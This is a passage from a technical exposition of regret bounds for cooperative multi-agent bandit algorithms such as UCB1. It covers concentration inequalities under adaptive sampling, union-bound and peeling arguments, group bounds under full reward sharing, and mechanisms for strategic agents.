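Even with a sharper constant, the logarithmic formula would be inaccurate for small gaps here. The solution of Han and colleagues approaches 2 ln T / Δ_i² for large gaps. At a gap of 0.2, this formula gives 576 pulls, fairly close to the full solution's 497. At a gap of 0.02, it gives about 57,600, more than three times the full solution's 17,100. Han and colleagues prove that the logarithmic formula is accurate only when every gap is much larger than σ√(K ln T / T), which is about 0.008 in this example with σ = 1/2. A gap of 0.02 is only two or three times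 that.

It is therefore worth comparing ℓ_i with T before relying on a bound of this kind. For one agent following UCB1 over 100,000 rounds, the threshold exceeds the horizon whenever the gap is below √(8 ln T / T), about 0.030. With a gap of 0.2, the threshold is below the horizon once the horizon exceeds about 1,460 rounds. With a gap of 0.02, the horizon must exceed about 248,500 rounds.

For options with smaller gaps, Δ_i · T is a better bound, since regret from an option cannot exceed its gap times the number of rounds. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi replace the leading term with it where that term is vacuous, and combining the two bounds gives a guarantee that does not depend on the gaps.

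## Bounding the chance that an estimate is badly wrong

After the threshold argument, we still have to bound the sum over all rounds of the chance that the best option's average is too low or option i's average is too high by a full confidence radius. Hoeffding's inequality bounds that chance when the number of rewards is fixed in advance. But a bandit agent decides how many rewards to collect as it goes, so the proof needs an extra step, which some published proofs omit.

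### Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed number of rewards

Take s independent rewards between 0 and 1 with mean μ, and let m_s be their average. For any margin c > 0, Hoeffding's inequality states that

P(m_s ≥ μ + c) ≤ exp(−2sc²),

and the same bound holds for P(m_s ≤ μ − c). Now let c be the UCB1 radius, √(2 ln t / s). Then 2sc² = 4 ln t, the number of rewards cancels, and the bound becomes exp(−4 ln t) = t^(−4). After 10 rounds, each kind of failure has a chance of at most 1 in 10,000. After 100,000 rounds the limit is 10^(−20).

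The proof also gives the sub-Gaussian version. Let D be the sum of the s rewards minus sμ. For any β > 0, D is at least sc exactly when exp(βD) is at least exp(βsc), so Markov's inequality gives

P(m_s ≥ μ + c) ≤ exp(−βsc) · E[exp(βD)].

Because the rewards are independent, the last expectation is a product of s factors, and the sub-Gaussian condition limits each factor to exp(σ²β²/2). The right-hand side is therefore at most exp(−βsc + sσ²β²/2). This holds for every β, and the best choice, β = c/σ², gives

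P(m_s ≥ μ + c) ≤ exp(−sc² / (2σ²)).

With σ = 1/2, this bound is Hoeffding's inequality. With the general radius σ√(2(ξ + 1) ln t / s), the bound is t^(−(ξ+1)), which is t^(−4) for UCB1, where ξ = 3.

Without the condition on the tails, the bound is much weaker. If the agent knows only that the variance is at most 1/4, Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of missing by the UCB1 radius to 1/(8 ln t). Over 100,000 rounds, these chances add up to about 1,200 instead of a small constant. For heavy-tailed rewards with finite variance, the analysis in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy Tails* (Dubey and Pentland, 2020) gives group regret of order T^(2/3) when agents use plain averages. The paper recovers a logarithmic bound with robust estimates such as the trimmed mean, which ignores any reward above a cutoff that rises with the number of observations.

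### The number of observations depends on the rewards

The most common mistake in these proofs is to condition on the count, N_i(t) = s, and apply Hoeffding's inequality as if the agent's average were an average of s independent draws. The count depends on the rewards, because the agent uses them to decide whether to keep pulling the option.

The running example shows how an agent that always picks the option with the higher observed average can go wrong. The two options have means 0.7 and 0.5, and ties go to option 1. The four possible starts are as follows.

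| First reward from option 1 | First reward from option 2 | Probability | Third pick | Option 1's expected average after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | option 1 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.35 | option 1 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | option 1 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | option 2 | 0 |

Weighted by probability, option 1's average is 0.6475, 0.0525 below its true mean of 0.7. After a lucky start, the agent pulls the option again, and the new reward brings the average back towards 0.7. After the unlucky start in the last row, the agent leaves, and the average stays at 0. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula for this case, which shows that option 2's average is also too low, by 0.0375.

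If the same agent continues for 100,000 rounds, option 1 ends with exactly one observation only when the run began as in the last row. So if its count is one, its average must be 0. Hoeffding's inequality with s = 1 would limit the chance of an average that low to exp(−2 × 0.7²) = 0.375.

Nie and colleagues prove that the average of every option is biased low or unbiased under any rule that meets two conditions. Raising an option's average must never make the agent less likely to pick that option, all else equal, and when the agent does not pick an option, that option's rewards must not affect which of the others it picks. With two options, the first condition is enough. Both conditions concern a fixed option at a fixed time. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the bias can turn positive when an analyst also lets the data decide when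 to stop and which option to report.

Under UCB1 the bias is small, since the agent keeps coming back to neglected options. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026) derive its size for long runs in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*. By their formula, the average for the worse option in the running example is about 0.1 standard errors too low in expectation after 100,000 rounds, while the confidence radius is more than nine standard errors. Khamaru and Zhang (2024) prove in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm* that each option's average under this kind of rule is approximately normal in the long run. Neither result can replace Hoeffding's inequality in a regret proof, because the proof needs a bound on very rare errors at every finite t.

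Low bias does not prevent overestimates either. Consider a sampling rule that tosses a fair coin until its average exceeds 0.5 by at least 1/√N, which is two standard errors, and then stops. For a fixed number of tosses, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of such an average by exp(−2) ≈ 0.135. But if tossing continues, the average eventually exceeds 0.5 by any fixed number of standard errors, so the chance that this rule has stopped on an overestimate approaches 1. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, note that such a rule exists for any fixed margin. UCB1 does not behave like this, but citing Hoeffding's inequality alone does not prove that.

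Landgren, Srivastava and Leonard (2016) make this mistake for groups in *Distributed Cooperative Decision-Making in Multiarmed Bandits*. They state that each agent's estimate is unbiased and then apply the tail of a normal distribution as if the counts were fixed. In their 2020 paper, they note that standard inequalities require a sample size independent of the sampled values, and they replace the step. The new bound has the same leading term up to a factor that can be made as close to 1 as desired, in exchange for a larger additive term. *Modeling Human Decision-making*, a paper on a related single-agent rule, now has an appendix that corrects the same mistake using the inequality of Garivier and Moulines.

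If the failure probability in a proof for a radius like UCB1's is exactly the fixed-count value after t rounds, with no extra factor such as t or ln t, the proof probably assumes a fixed count.

### A union bound over every possible count

The simplest fix is to allow for every number of pulls the agent might have made. We can treat the rewards of option i as drawn before the run begins, with each pull revealing the next one. The agent's decisions determine how many rewards it sees but do not change their values. Let m_{i,s} be the average of the first s rewards. For each fixed s, this is an average of s independent draws, so Hoeffding's inequality applies.

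After t rounds the agent's average is one of m_{i,1}, m_{i,2}, …, m_{i,t}. If it is too high by the UCB1 radius, then at least one of these t averages is too high by the radius that belongs to its own count. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (this is the union bound), so

P(overestimate after round t) ≤ t · t^(−4) = t^(−3).

The chance of underestimating the best option has the same bound, so the chance that either error occurs in round t is at most 2t^(−3). These bounds sum to about 2.40 over all rounds.

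Auer and colleagues add up slightly more than they need to. They consider every possible count of the best option together with every possible count of option i, which makes at most t² pairs. Each pair can fail in two ways with probability at most t^(−4), so the bound for round t is 2t^(−2), and

Σ_t 2t^(−2) = π²/3 ≈ 3.29.

Adding the threshold, with 1 for rounding it up to a whole number, completes the theorem for a single agent that uses UCB1:

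E[n_i(T)] ≤ 8 ln T / Δ_i² + 1 + π²/3.

In the running example, the right-hand side is 2,302.6 + 1 + 3.3 = 2,306.9 pulls of the worse option, so the regret is at most 461.4.

The constant π²/3 is larger than necessary. Pulls beyond the threshold can happen only after the agent has pulled option i ℓ_i times, so the sum can start at round 2,303. From that round on, the terms 2t^(−3) add up to about 2 × 10^(−7). For one agent, almost all of the bound comes from the threshold, and a tighter bound on rare failures is useful mainly because it allows a narrower confidence radius.

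The union bound limits how narrow the radius can be. With a general ξ, it gives a failure probability of t · t^(−(ξ+1)) = t^(−ξ), which has a finite sum over all rounds only if ξ > 1. This is why the bound of Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi requires ξ > 1. Counting pairs adds another factor of t and would require ξ > 2, which UCB1 satisfies with ξ = 3.

The argument is even shorter when the agent knows the horizon T. *Bandit theory part I* uses the radius √(2 ln T / N) and cites Hoeffding's inequality for the claim that, with probability at least 1 − 1/T, no option's upper bound falls below its mean in any round. The missing step is a union bound over the K options and at most T counts for each. Each bound fails with probability at most T^(−4), so the total failure probability is at most K/T³. In the example this is 2 × 10^(−15), far below 1/T.

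### Grouping the counts into blocks

The union bound treats the averages after 5,000 and 5,001 rewards as separate chances of failure, although the two averages are nearly equal. Garivier (2013), in *Informational Confidence Bounds for Self-Normalized Averages and Applications*, calls the union bound "overly pessimistic" in most cases. Peeling groups neighbouring counts into blocks and bounds the chance of failure once per block. The blocks grow geometrically, so few are needed.

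The argument starts from a quantity that behaves well whatever the count turns out to be. Let N be the number of rewards the agent has seen from the option, let S be their sum, and define, for a fixed β > 0,

W(t) = exp(β(S − μN) − σ²β²N/2).

W starts at 1 and changes only in rounds when the agent pulls the option. Each pull multiplies W by exp(β(X − μ) − σ²β²/2), whose expected value is at most 1 by the sub-Gaussian condition. This holds however the agent's choice depends on earlier rewards, because the agent chooses before the reward X arrives. The expected value of W(t) is therefore at most 1 in every round, although N is random.

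Markov's inequality now says that W(t) reaches exp(x) with probability at most exp(−x). Taking logarithms and rearranging, this means that with probability at least 1 − exp(−x),

S − μN < x/β + σ²βN/2.

If N were known, the best choice would be β = √(2x/N)/σ, and dividing by N would give the radius σ√(2x/N). But β has to be fixed before N is known, so Garivier and Moulines divide the possible counts into blocks that run from (1 + η)^(k−1) to (1 + η)^k and choose one β for each block, suited to a count near its middle. With η = 0.3, the radius is only about 0.2% wider for a count at the edge of its block, and 44 blocks cover every count up to 100,000.

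A union bound over the blocks then gives their inequality. For rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that the average after t rounds is too high by more than δ/√N is at most

⌈ln t / ln(1 + η)⌉ · exp(−2δ²(1 − η²/16)),

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a fixed count, Hoeffding's inequality gives exp(−2δ²). The random count costs a factor of order ln t, where the union bound costs t, and it lowers the exponent slightly. Garivier and Moulines say they cannot rule out that a sharper inequality exists. Their example of a rule that goes wrong for any fixed δ shows, however, that a random count must cost something.

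Here is what each method gives for the UCB1 radius after 100,000 rounds, for a failure in one direction:

| Method | Chance of failure at most |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality, if the count were fixed | 10^(−20) |
| Peeling with η = 0.3 | 6 × 10^(−19) |
| Union bound over all counts | 10^(−15) |

Peeling hardly improves the bound for UCB1, because 10^(−15) is already negligible, but it does help with narrower radii. At ξ = 1 the union bound gives a chance of 1/t in each round, which makes the bound on regret infinite. Peeling gives roughly 3.8 ln t · t^(−1.99), and over all rounds in which the agent has a choice, underestimates and overestimates together add fewer than 9 expected pulls. The threshold at ξ = 1 is 1,152 pulls, so the bound on regret in the running example is about 232, compared with 461 for UCB1 and 262 for the union bound at its best value of ξ.

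Peeling works for any ξ > 0 by the same calculation. When η is small, the failure probability falls roughly like ln t · t^(−(ξ+1)), and the sum of these terms over t is finite because ξ + 1 > 1. The additive term still grows without limit as ξ approaches 0.

### Bounds that hold in every round at once

So far, each bound has covered a single round, and the proof has added up the failure probabilities over rounds. The quantity W gives a stronger bound that covers all rounds at once. W is a supermartingale, which means that its expected next value, given the past, is never more than its current value. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays games that are fair or worse. The chance that this wealth ever reaches 1/p is at most p. This maximal inequality replaces Markov's inequality, which covers only one time.

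With this replacement, Garivier and Moulines show that the peeling bound holds for all rounds up to T simultaneously, with the same number of blocks as for round T alone. Garivier removes the horizon by letting the allowed deviation grow with a term proportional to ln ln N inside the square root, so that his bound holds for every count N. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem on how far running averages stray in the long run, implies that the allowed deviation needs a term of about this size for such a bound to hold.

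A second way to deal with the unknown β is to average over it, which is the method of mixtures. An average of many gamblers' wealths is still the wealth of someone who plays fair or worse games, so the maximal inequality applies to it too. If the weights on β follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/σ², the average works out to

exp((S − μN)² / (2σ²(N + 1))) / √(N + 1).

This reaches 1/p with probability at most p. Solving for the deviation shows that, with probability at least 1 − p, the agent's average m satisfies in every round

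|m − μ| ≤ (σ/N) · √((N + 1)(2 ln(1/p) + ln(N + 1))).

No block, horizon or list of possible counts appears in it.

Such a bound makes the regret proof very short. Suppose an agent that knows T uses this radius with p = 1/T. With probability at least 1 − 2/T, both estimates in the running example stay within their radii for the whole run. The agent then pulls the worse option only while twice its radius exceeds the gap, and solving for N gives 742 pulls. If either estimate falls outside its radius, the agent pulls the worse option at most T times, which adds at most T · 2/T = 2 to the expected count. The bound is therefore 744 pulls, or a regret of about 149, compared with 461 for UCB1.

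We compare the radii for 500 observations of one option, which is about the number UCB1 makes of the worse option in the running example. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and we allow a 1 in 100,000 chance that the estimate fails in either direction.

| Method | Radius | Where it holds | Needs the horizon T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0.110 | only for a count fixed in advance | no |
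| Mixtures | 0.121 | every round, without end | no |
| Peeling, η = 0.3 | 0.127 | every round up to T | yes |
| Peeling with a ln ln N term | 0.145 | every round, without end | no |
| Union bound over all counts | 0.154 | every round up to T | yes |

The mixture bound is only 10% wider than the radius for a fixed count. UCB1's radius at the end of the run is 0.215 because its failure probability must be much smaller than the table requires.

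Papers often quote simplified versions that are wider than necessary. *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses the radius 2σ√(ln(T/p) / N), taken from a 2011 theorem by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. In the comparison above, this is about 0.22, wider than the plain union bound. This radius also allows observations to have different weights, provided each weight is fixed before its reward arrives. The threshold is proportional to the square of the constant in the radius, so a radius 1.8 times as wide as the mixture bound makes the leading term about three times as large.

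### What changes with several agents

When agents share rewards, an agent's count can rise by more than one per round. Under full sharing, an agent in a group of M has seen up to Mt rewards from an option after t rounds, so the union bound has to cover Mt counts. The bound on the chance of an overestimate after round t becomes M · t^(−3), which is ten times the single-agent value in the running example with ten agents. Peeling replaces ln t with ln(Mt), and the number of blocks rises only from 44 to 53. The mixture bound does not change, because it depends only on the count actually reached.

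Madhushani and Leonard (2021), in *When to Call Your Neighbor?*, have an additive term of this kind. It grows with the logarithm of the number of agents whose rewards each agent can see. A proof for a group that copies the single-agent sum without any factor of M or ln M has probably overlooked the extra counts. (The bound also has to add up these failures over all M agents, each of which may act on a bad estimate.)

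Several rewards from one option can now arrive in the same round. The stack-of-cards picture still holds if the agents' draws are put in a fixed order, say by agent number. All agents choose before any of them sees that round's rewards, so each card is still a fresh draw, provided the rewards within the round are independent. If ten agents pull the option in a round, W is multiplied by ten factors, and independence makes the expected value of their product equal the product of their expected values. Landgren and colleagues use independence at this step in their 2020 proof, for agents that average their estimates over a network and so hold weighted sums of rewards.

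If the ten rewards are copies of one draw, the product becomes exp(10β(X − μ)), and the sub-Gaussian condition bounds its expected value by exp(100σ²β²/2) instead of exp(10σ²β²/2). The deduction in W must then be ten times as large to keep the expected value of W at 1 or less, so the radius must use ten times the variance parameter.

The last requirement is that an agent's decision to share a reward depend only on the past, as its decision to pull does in the step for W. This fails if the agent looks at a reward before deciding whether to send it. Suppose the worse option gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, two agents pull it equally often, and the first sends the second only the 1s. For every 100 pulls by each agent, the second agent sees about 100 rewards of its own, half of them 1s, plus about 50 extra 1s. Its average settles near 100/150 = 0.667 instead of 0.5. More data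 does not correct this, so no confidence radius that shrinks to zero remains valid.

Sharing rules can still depend on the estimates. In Madhushani and Leonard's protocol, an agent sends its reward only when the option it picked did not have the highest average at the time. Whether it sends a message is random, but this depends only on earlier rewards and the agent's choice, so it is known before the new reward arrives. They identify this property as the key to their tail bound.

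## The group bound when every agent sees every reward

Under full sharing, the group has one pooled observation count for each option, written N_i(t) with no agent index. All agents compute the same averages and the same confidence radii, √(2 ln t / N_i(t)), so the threshold argument applies to all of them at once. Once the group has pulled option i at least ℓ_i times in total, an agent picks it again only if a pooled average is off by at least its confidence radius.

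For UCB1 and independent rewards between 0 and 1, this gives

E[Σ_a n_i^a(T)] ≤ 8 ln T / Δ_i² + M + F_i,

where F_i is the expected number of pulls that the group makes beyond the threshold because an estimate has failed. Multiplying by the gap and summing over the suboptimal options gives the group bound:

R(T) ≤ Σ_i 8 ln T / Δ_i + Σ_i (M + F_i) Δ_i.

The leading term does not contain M. In the running example it is 460.5 for the whole group, or about 46 per agent. Without sharing, the ten agents' leading terms add up to 4,605.

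The second sum does grow with M because agents choose at the same moment and can exceed the threshold together. They also rely on the same estimates, so an error in those estimates misleads all of them.

### Overshooting the threshold

A lone agent adds one pull at a time and stops exactly at the threshold, but a group can pass it by adding up to M pulls in a single round. In the last round that begins with the pooled count below ℓ_i, the count starts at ℓ_i − 1 or less. At most M agents pull the option in that round, so the count is at most ℓ_i + M − 1 afterward. Since ℓ_i is 8 ln T / Δ_i² rounded up, this total is at most 8 ln T / Δ_i² + M.

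If the ten agents of the running example break ties the same way and first try the options in the same order, their pooled count rises in steps of ten. At 2,300 it is three short of the threshold, so all ten may pick the worse option once more and bring the count to 2,310. The seven pulls past the threshold add 1.4 to the regret, which is small compared with 460.

It matters when the group is large and the gap is wide. With a gap of 0.5, the threshold is only 369 pulls, but if 1,000 agents each start by trying every option once, they pull the worse option 1,000 times before any of them has a choice to make.

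Some regret of this kind is unavoidable. *Decentralized Cooperative Stochastic Bandits* (Martínez-Rubio, Kanade and Rebeschini, 2018) points out that the group makes M pulls in the first round with no information about any option. A rule that treats the options alike must therefore give each about M/K pulls, which adds about (M/K) · Σ_i Δ_i to the regret. UCB1's opening adds K times as much, because every agent tries every option. A group can avoid most of the difference by dividing the options among its members in the first round. For moderate M this barely changes the bound, since the opening pulls count towards the threshold anyway.

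*Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* (2021) studies a related problem in which agents also see information about the options before each choice. It calls the additive terms in its upper bounds "burn-in" terms and attributes them to parallelism.

Kolla and colleagues' bound for the fully connected network has no overshoot term. Their proof counts the group's pulls one at a time and removes an agent as soon as it has seen enough, which doesn't match what happens when ten agents choose at once. Correcting this adds M − 1 pulls per option but doesn't change the order of the bound, because another term already grows in proportion to M.

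### When a shared estimate fails

If the pooled average of the worse option is too high by a full radius, all M agents may pick that option in the same round, because they all use that average. F_i is therefore at most M times the expected number of rounds that begin at or above the threshold and in which an estimate fails.

The simplest way to bound that number is the union bound, which here has to cover Mt pooled counts. The chance that either estimate fails after round t is at most

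2 · Mt · t^(−4) = 2M t^(−3).

Over all rounds these terms add up to 2.4M, where the factor of M comes from the number of counts the proof has to cover. Each failure can lead M agents to act on a bad estimate, so F_i is at most 2.4M².

For ten agents this is 240 pulls, about a tenth of the leading term. For 100 agents it is 24,041 pulls, more than ten times the leading term of 2,303. The bound therefore overestimates the regret from extremely rare errors, attributing nearly all of the hundred agents' regret to them. Most of the M² disappears when the proof uses more of what is known about the group.

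- The sum can skip the first round. With at least two options, agents are still trying each one for the first time, and an estimate cannot mislead them. This leaves 0.40M².
- Peeling replaces the factor Mt with a factor of order ln(Mt). F_i is then of order M ln M.
- If the agents break ties the same way, they always choose alike, and the pooled count is always a multiple of M. It can take only t values after t rounds instead of Mt. The second factor of M vanishes and F_i is at most 0.40M.
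- The group cannot reach the threshold before round ℓ_i / M, because the pooled count rises by at most M per round. Failures before that round are already covered by the threshold. Starting the sum there gives roughly M⁴ / ℓ_i², as long as ℓ_i / M is well above 1.

The table gives the resulting bounds on F_i for the worse option in the running example, where the leading term is 2,303 pulls. The last row uses a different radius, discussed below.

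| How the proof counts failures | Size | M = 10 | M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union bound over Mt counts, all rounds | 2.4M² | 240 | 24,041 |
| The same, without the first round | 0.40M² | 40 | 4,041 |
| Peeling with η = 0.3, without the first round | order M ln M | 21 | 359 |
| Shared tie-breaking, without the first round | 0.40M | 4 | 40 |
| Union bound over Mt counts, from round ℓ_i / M | about M⁴ / ℓ_i² | 0.002 | 18 |
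| Radius with ln(Mt), all rounds | 2.4 / M² | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

The late start improves the bound the most at these group sizes, and it needs no assumption about ties. For 100 agents, it lowers the bound on group regret from 5,289 to 484. The improvement shrinks as the group grows, because a larger group reaches the threshold sooner, when failures are still fairly likely. At about 330 agents, F_i exceeds the leading term again, and from that size on the proof needs peeling or shared tie-breaking.

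Kolla and colleagues remove the logarithm from M ln M as well. After the opening rounds of their rule, each agent in a fully connected group has at least M observations of every option, so the count lies between M and Mt. The ratio of these two numbers is t whatever the size of the group, and the number of blocks does not depend on M. Their additive term has a free constant β, the ratio between neighbouring blocks. At its best value, about 0.77, the term comes to roughly 2.7M pulls per option, or 27 for ten agents. (They replace the sum over rounds with an integral that loses the first round's term, which does no harm because the agents have no choice in that round.)

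A factor of M remains in nearly all of these versions. Agents that learn separately have the same factor, but there it arises because each has its own small chance of being misled. Under full sharing, the expected regret from these failures is similar, but each failure adds M gaps to the group's regret at once.

#### A wider radius

The other remedy is to make failures rarer by giving each agent the radius √(2 ln(Mt) / N_i(t)), where the logarithm uses the group's total pulls, Mt, instead of the round number t. For a fixed count, the chance of a failure in one direction is then at most (Mt)^(−4). A union bound over Mt counts gives 2(Mt)^(−3) for both directions. Multiplying by M agents and summing over rounds gives about 2.4 / M², which is negligible.

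The price is a higher threshold, because the wider radius takes longer to shrink to half the gap:

ℓ_i = 8 ln(MT) / Δ_i², rounded up.

In the running example this is 2,764 pulls for ten agents and 3,224 for 100, against 2,303 for the original radius. With the overshoot of order M, the regret bound is 555 for ten agents and 665 for 100. The bound for 100 agents is better than the 5,289 from the crudest version, but both bounds are worse than the 484 that the original radius achieves with a more careful sum. Changing the radius to make the proof easier makes the group explore more than it needs to.

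For the same reason, another paper's bound can have ln(MT) in its leading term and still be correct. Either the rule has a wider radius, or the proof accounts for the extra counts in the threshold instead of in the additive term.

#### Additive terms that grow faster

The additive term can grow much faster than M² when sharing is unreliable. Xu, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits on Stochastic Block Models*, let each pair of agents communicate in a given round with probability p. When all agents face the same reward distributions, they bound the average regret per agent by a constant times

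Σ_i ln T / (MΔ_i) + K / p^(M²).

Multiplying the first term by M gives a group total that does not depend on the group's size, as under full sharing. With p = 1, the second term is K per agent, or MK for the group. With p = 0.9 and ten agents, 1/p^(M²) is about 37,600, so for two options the second term is about 75,000 per agent, which exceeds the 20,000 that an agent in the running example can lose at most.

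The exponent comes from waiting for every link to be up in the same round. Ten agents have only 45 links, and the expected wait for all 45 to be up at once is about 115 rounds. The true delay is even shorter because messages do not all need to arrive in the same round. The bound describes the growth with T correctly, but its value is not useful at this horizon.

### One agent with MT pulls

A group comes closest to being a single learner under full sharing, but there is some disagreement over which single learner is the right benchmark. Martínez-Rubio and colleagues aim for the regret of one agent that makes MT pulls in sequence. Dubey and Pentland call this benchmark incorrect and argue for a central agent that makes M pulls in each of T rounds, since that agent has the same information as a fully connected group.

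An agent that pulls in sequence sees each reward before it chooses again, while a group of M agents chooses M pulls at once and then sees all M rewards. The sequential agent can imitate the group by ignoring new rewards until it has finished a block of M pulls, so the best sequential rule cannot do worse than the best group rule. *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* uses a reduction of this kind to show that, in the worst case, parallel learners have at least as much regret as a sequential learner with the same total number of pulls.

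The MT benchmark is therefore a valid lower bound, although a group may be unable to reach it. Using ln(MT) instead of ln T changes the leading term little when M is fixed and T is large, because ln(MT) = ln T + ln M. In the running example, the ratio of ln(MT) to ln T is 1.2 for 10 agents and 1.4 for 100, and it approaches 1 as T grows.

UCB1's leading term for a single agent with a million pulls is 8 ln(1,000,000) / 0.2 = 553, more than the group's 461, although the group has not learned faster than a sequential agent could. The difference arises because UCB1's confidence radius grows with the learner's round count. That count rises ten times as fast for the sequential agent, so it explores slightly more.

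The actual regret is well below either figure. Han, Khamaru and Zhang's formula for UCB1's pull counts, applied to a million pulls with the group's radius at the end of the run, gives about 550 pulls of the worse option, or a group regret of about 110. Ten separate agents would each have a regret of about 99, or 990 in total. The bounds overstate both regrets by similar factors, so they give nearly the same saving, roughly nine-tenths.

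### A bound that does not depend on the gaps

For very small gaps, the leading term is again weaker than the trivial bound, which is Δ_i · MT for a group. Splitting the options at a gap cutoff D combines the two into a bound that holds for all gaps.

Each pull of an option with a gap of at most D adds at most D to the regret. The group makes at most MT such pulls, so these options add at most D · MT in total, no matter how the pulls are divided among them.

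Each option with a gap above D has a leading term below 8 ln T / D. There are fewer than K such options, so together they contribute at most 8K ln T / D, plus the additive terms.

Raising D makes the first amount larger and the second smaller. They are equal when

D = √(8K ln T / (MT)),

and the sum is then

R(T) ≤ √(32 K M T ln T) + Σ_i (M + F_i) Δ_i.

For two options the split is unnecessary, because the only suboptimal option falls on one side of the cutoff. Apart from the additive term, its regret is at most the smaller of Δ · MT and 8 ln T / Δ. The two bounds are equal at a gap of √(8 ln T / (MT)), which is 0.0096 in the running example, and the regret there is at most 9,597. Ten separate agents each have a worst-case bound of 3,035, at a gap of 0.030, for a total of 30,349.

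Sharing therefore reduces the worst-case bound by a factor of √M rather than M. A group that pools its observations can resolve smaller gaps, so its worst-case gap is smaller than it would be without sharing, and at that gap it still has to spend most of the run finding out which option is better.

Sharing helps in the example with means 0.7 and 0.68, where one agent's threshold of about 230,000 pulls exceeded its run of 100,000 rounds. Ten agents make a million pulls between them, so the group can reach that threshold. The group's leading term is 4,605, while always picking the worse option would give a group regret of 20,000. For ten agents that do not share, the formula gives 46,052, which is useless because it exceeds 20,000.

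The factor MT under the root matches other results on the best achievable worst case. For one agent, *Bandit theory part I* gives a hardest gap of order 1/√T and a worst-case lower bound of order √(KT). According to *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025), when all groups have the same options, the problem is essentially one bandit with the horizon multiplied by the number of groups. Replacing T with MT in √(KT) gives √(KMT), so, ignoring additive terms, the bound above is too large by at most a factor of order √(ln T).

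### Agents that look after themselves

So far every agent has followed the common rule because the group told it to, but an agent that cares only about its own reward might prefer to let the others explore. Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, ask whether full sharing can still work with such agents. They allow no payments or binding contracts, so an agent's only leverage over the others is the information it can withhold.

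In Barnea and colleagues' mechanism, each agent compares the future reward it expects from staying in the group with what it expects from learning alone, and leaves for good when staying is no better. In every round, agents first reveal which option they picked, and only those that picked the prescribed one then receive the others' rewards. An agent that skips its share of the exploring therefore cannot collect the results and then quit. Barnea and colleagues prove that no agent gains by deviating if the others comply.

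They also prove that the mechanism does not raise any agent's regret when the common rule is symmetric, meaning that it always prescribes the same option to everyone. Regret here is an average over a known prior distribution of bandit problems. Full sharing with UCB1 and a common tie-breaking rule is symmetric, so each agent incurs exactly 1/M of the group's regret and explores as much as every other agent.

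For this case they give a short version of the group bound. All agents pick the option with the highest upper bound, using the radius √(2 ln(TK) / N_i). Because the rule knows T, one event covers the whole run: with probability at least 1 − 1/T every estimate stays within its radius. Now consider the last round in which the group picks option i. Its pooled count at the start of that round is at most about 8 ln T / Δ_i², since otherwise the radius would be too narrow for the option to win. The round itself adds M pulls. Dividing by M and multiplying by the gap, each agent's regret is at most

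Σ_i 8 ln T / (MΔ_i) + K,

up to a constant factor. The unlikely event adds at most 1 per agent, because an agent can lose at most T with probability 1/T.

The K term again accounts for the overshoot of one extra pull per option for each agent. The precise term is Σ_i Δ_i, which is 0.2 rather than 2 in the running example. The proof has no M² or M ln M term because it uses a single event for the whole run instead of a sum over rounds.

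With ln(TK) in the radius, the threshold should be 8 ln(TK) / Δ_i², which is 2,441 pulls in the running example instead of 2,303. This correction raises the bound per agent from about 46 to 49. It does not affect the theorem, because Barnea and colleagues state their result only up to constants.

They also analyse successive elimination, which divides the agents evenly among the remaining options and drops an option once its upper bound falls below another's lower bound. Each agent's regret is of order K ln T / (MΔ_min), where Δ_min is the smallest gap, with no separate K term. The proof gives a constant of 64, so the bound in the running example is 737 per agent, 16 times the leading term for UCB1.

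Omitting K also makes the bound wrong for very large groups. The bound goes to zero as M grows, but some agents have to pull the worse option in the first round, before anyone has seen a reward, and each of them loses the full gap, so some additive term has to remain. *Individual Regret in Cooperative Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) includes one in its worst-case lower bound for a single agent's regret, which is of order √(KT/M) + √K.

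### How the bounds scale

The table compares M separate agents with M agents that share everything. It assumes shared tie-breaking, so the additive term is of order M per option. With the plain union bound over all counts, the entry for full sharing would be M²K for the group and MK per agent. The gap-free rows leave out constants and additive terms. The figures are for the running example's ten agents and 100,000 rounds, and the worst-case figures use the worst possible gap between two options.

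| Part of the bound | Group, no sharing | Group, full sharing | Each agent, no sharing | Each agent, full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading term | M · Σ_i 8 ln T / Δ_i | Σ_i 8 ln T / Δ_i | Σ_i 8 ln T / Δ_i | Σ_i 8 ln T / (MΔ_i) |
| Leading term, example | 4,605 | 461 | 461 | 46 |
| Additive term | order MK | order MK | order K | order K |
| Gap-free bound | M√(KT ln T) | √(KMT ln T) | √(KT ln T) | √(KT ln T / M) |
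| Gap-free bound, example | 30,349 | 9,597 | 3,035 | 960 |

Sharing rewards does not reduce the additive term, which limits how much a larger group can help its members. Each agent's share of the leading term is 4.6 with 100 agents and 0.46 with 1,000. Every agent still tries the worse option once at the start, which adds 0.2 to its regret. With more than about 2,300 agents, that single pull adds more regret than the agent's share of the leading term.

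## The group bound when agents see only their neighbours' rewards

The threshold limits the number of observations an agent has, while regret depends on the number of pulls agents make. Under full sharing this difference is easy to handle, because every agent's observation count equals the group's pull count. On a graph with missing links the counts can differ, because a pull raises the observation counts of only the agent that made it and that agent's neighbours. A pull by a well-connected agent therefore adds to many agents' counts, while a pull at the edge of the network adds to few.

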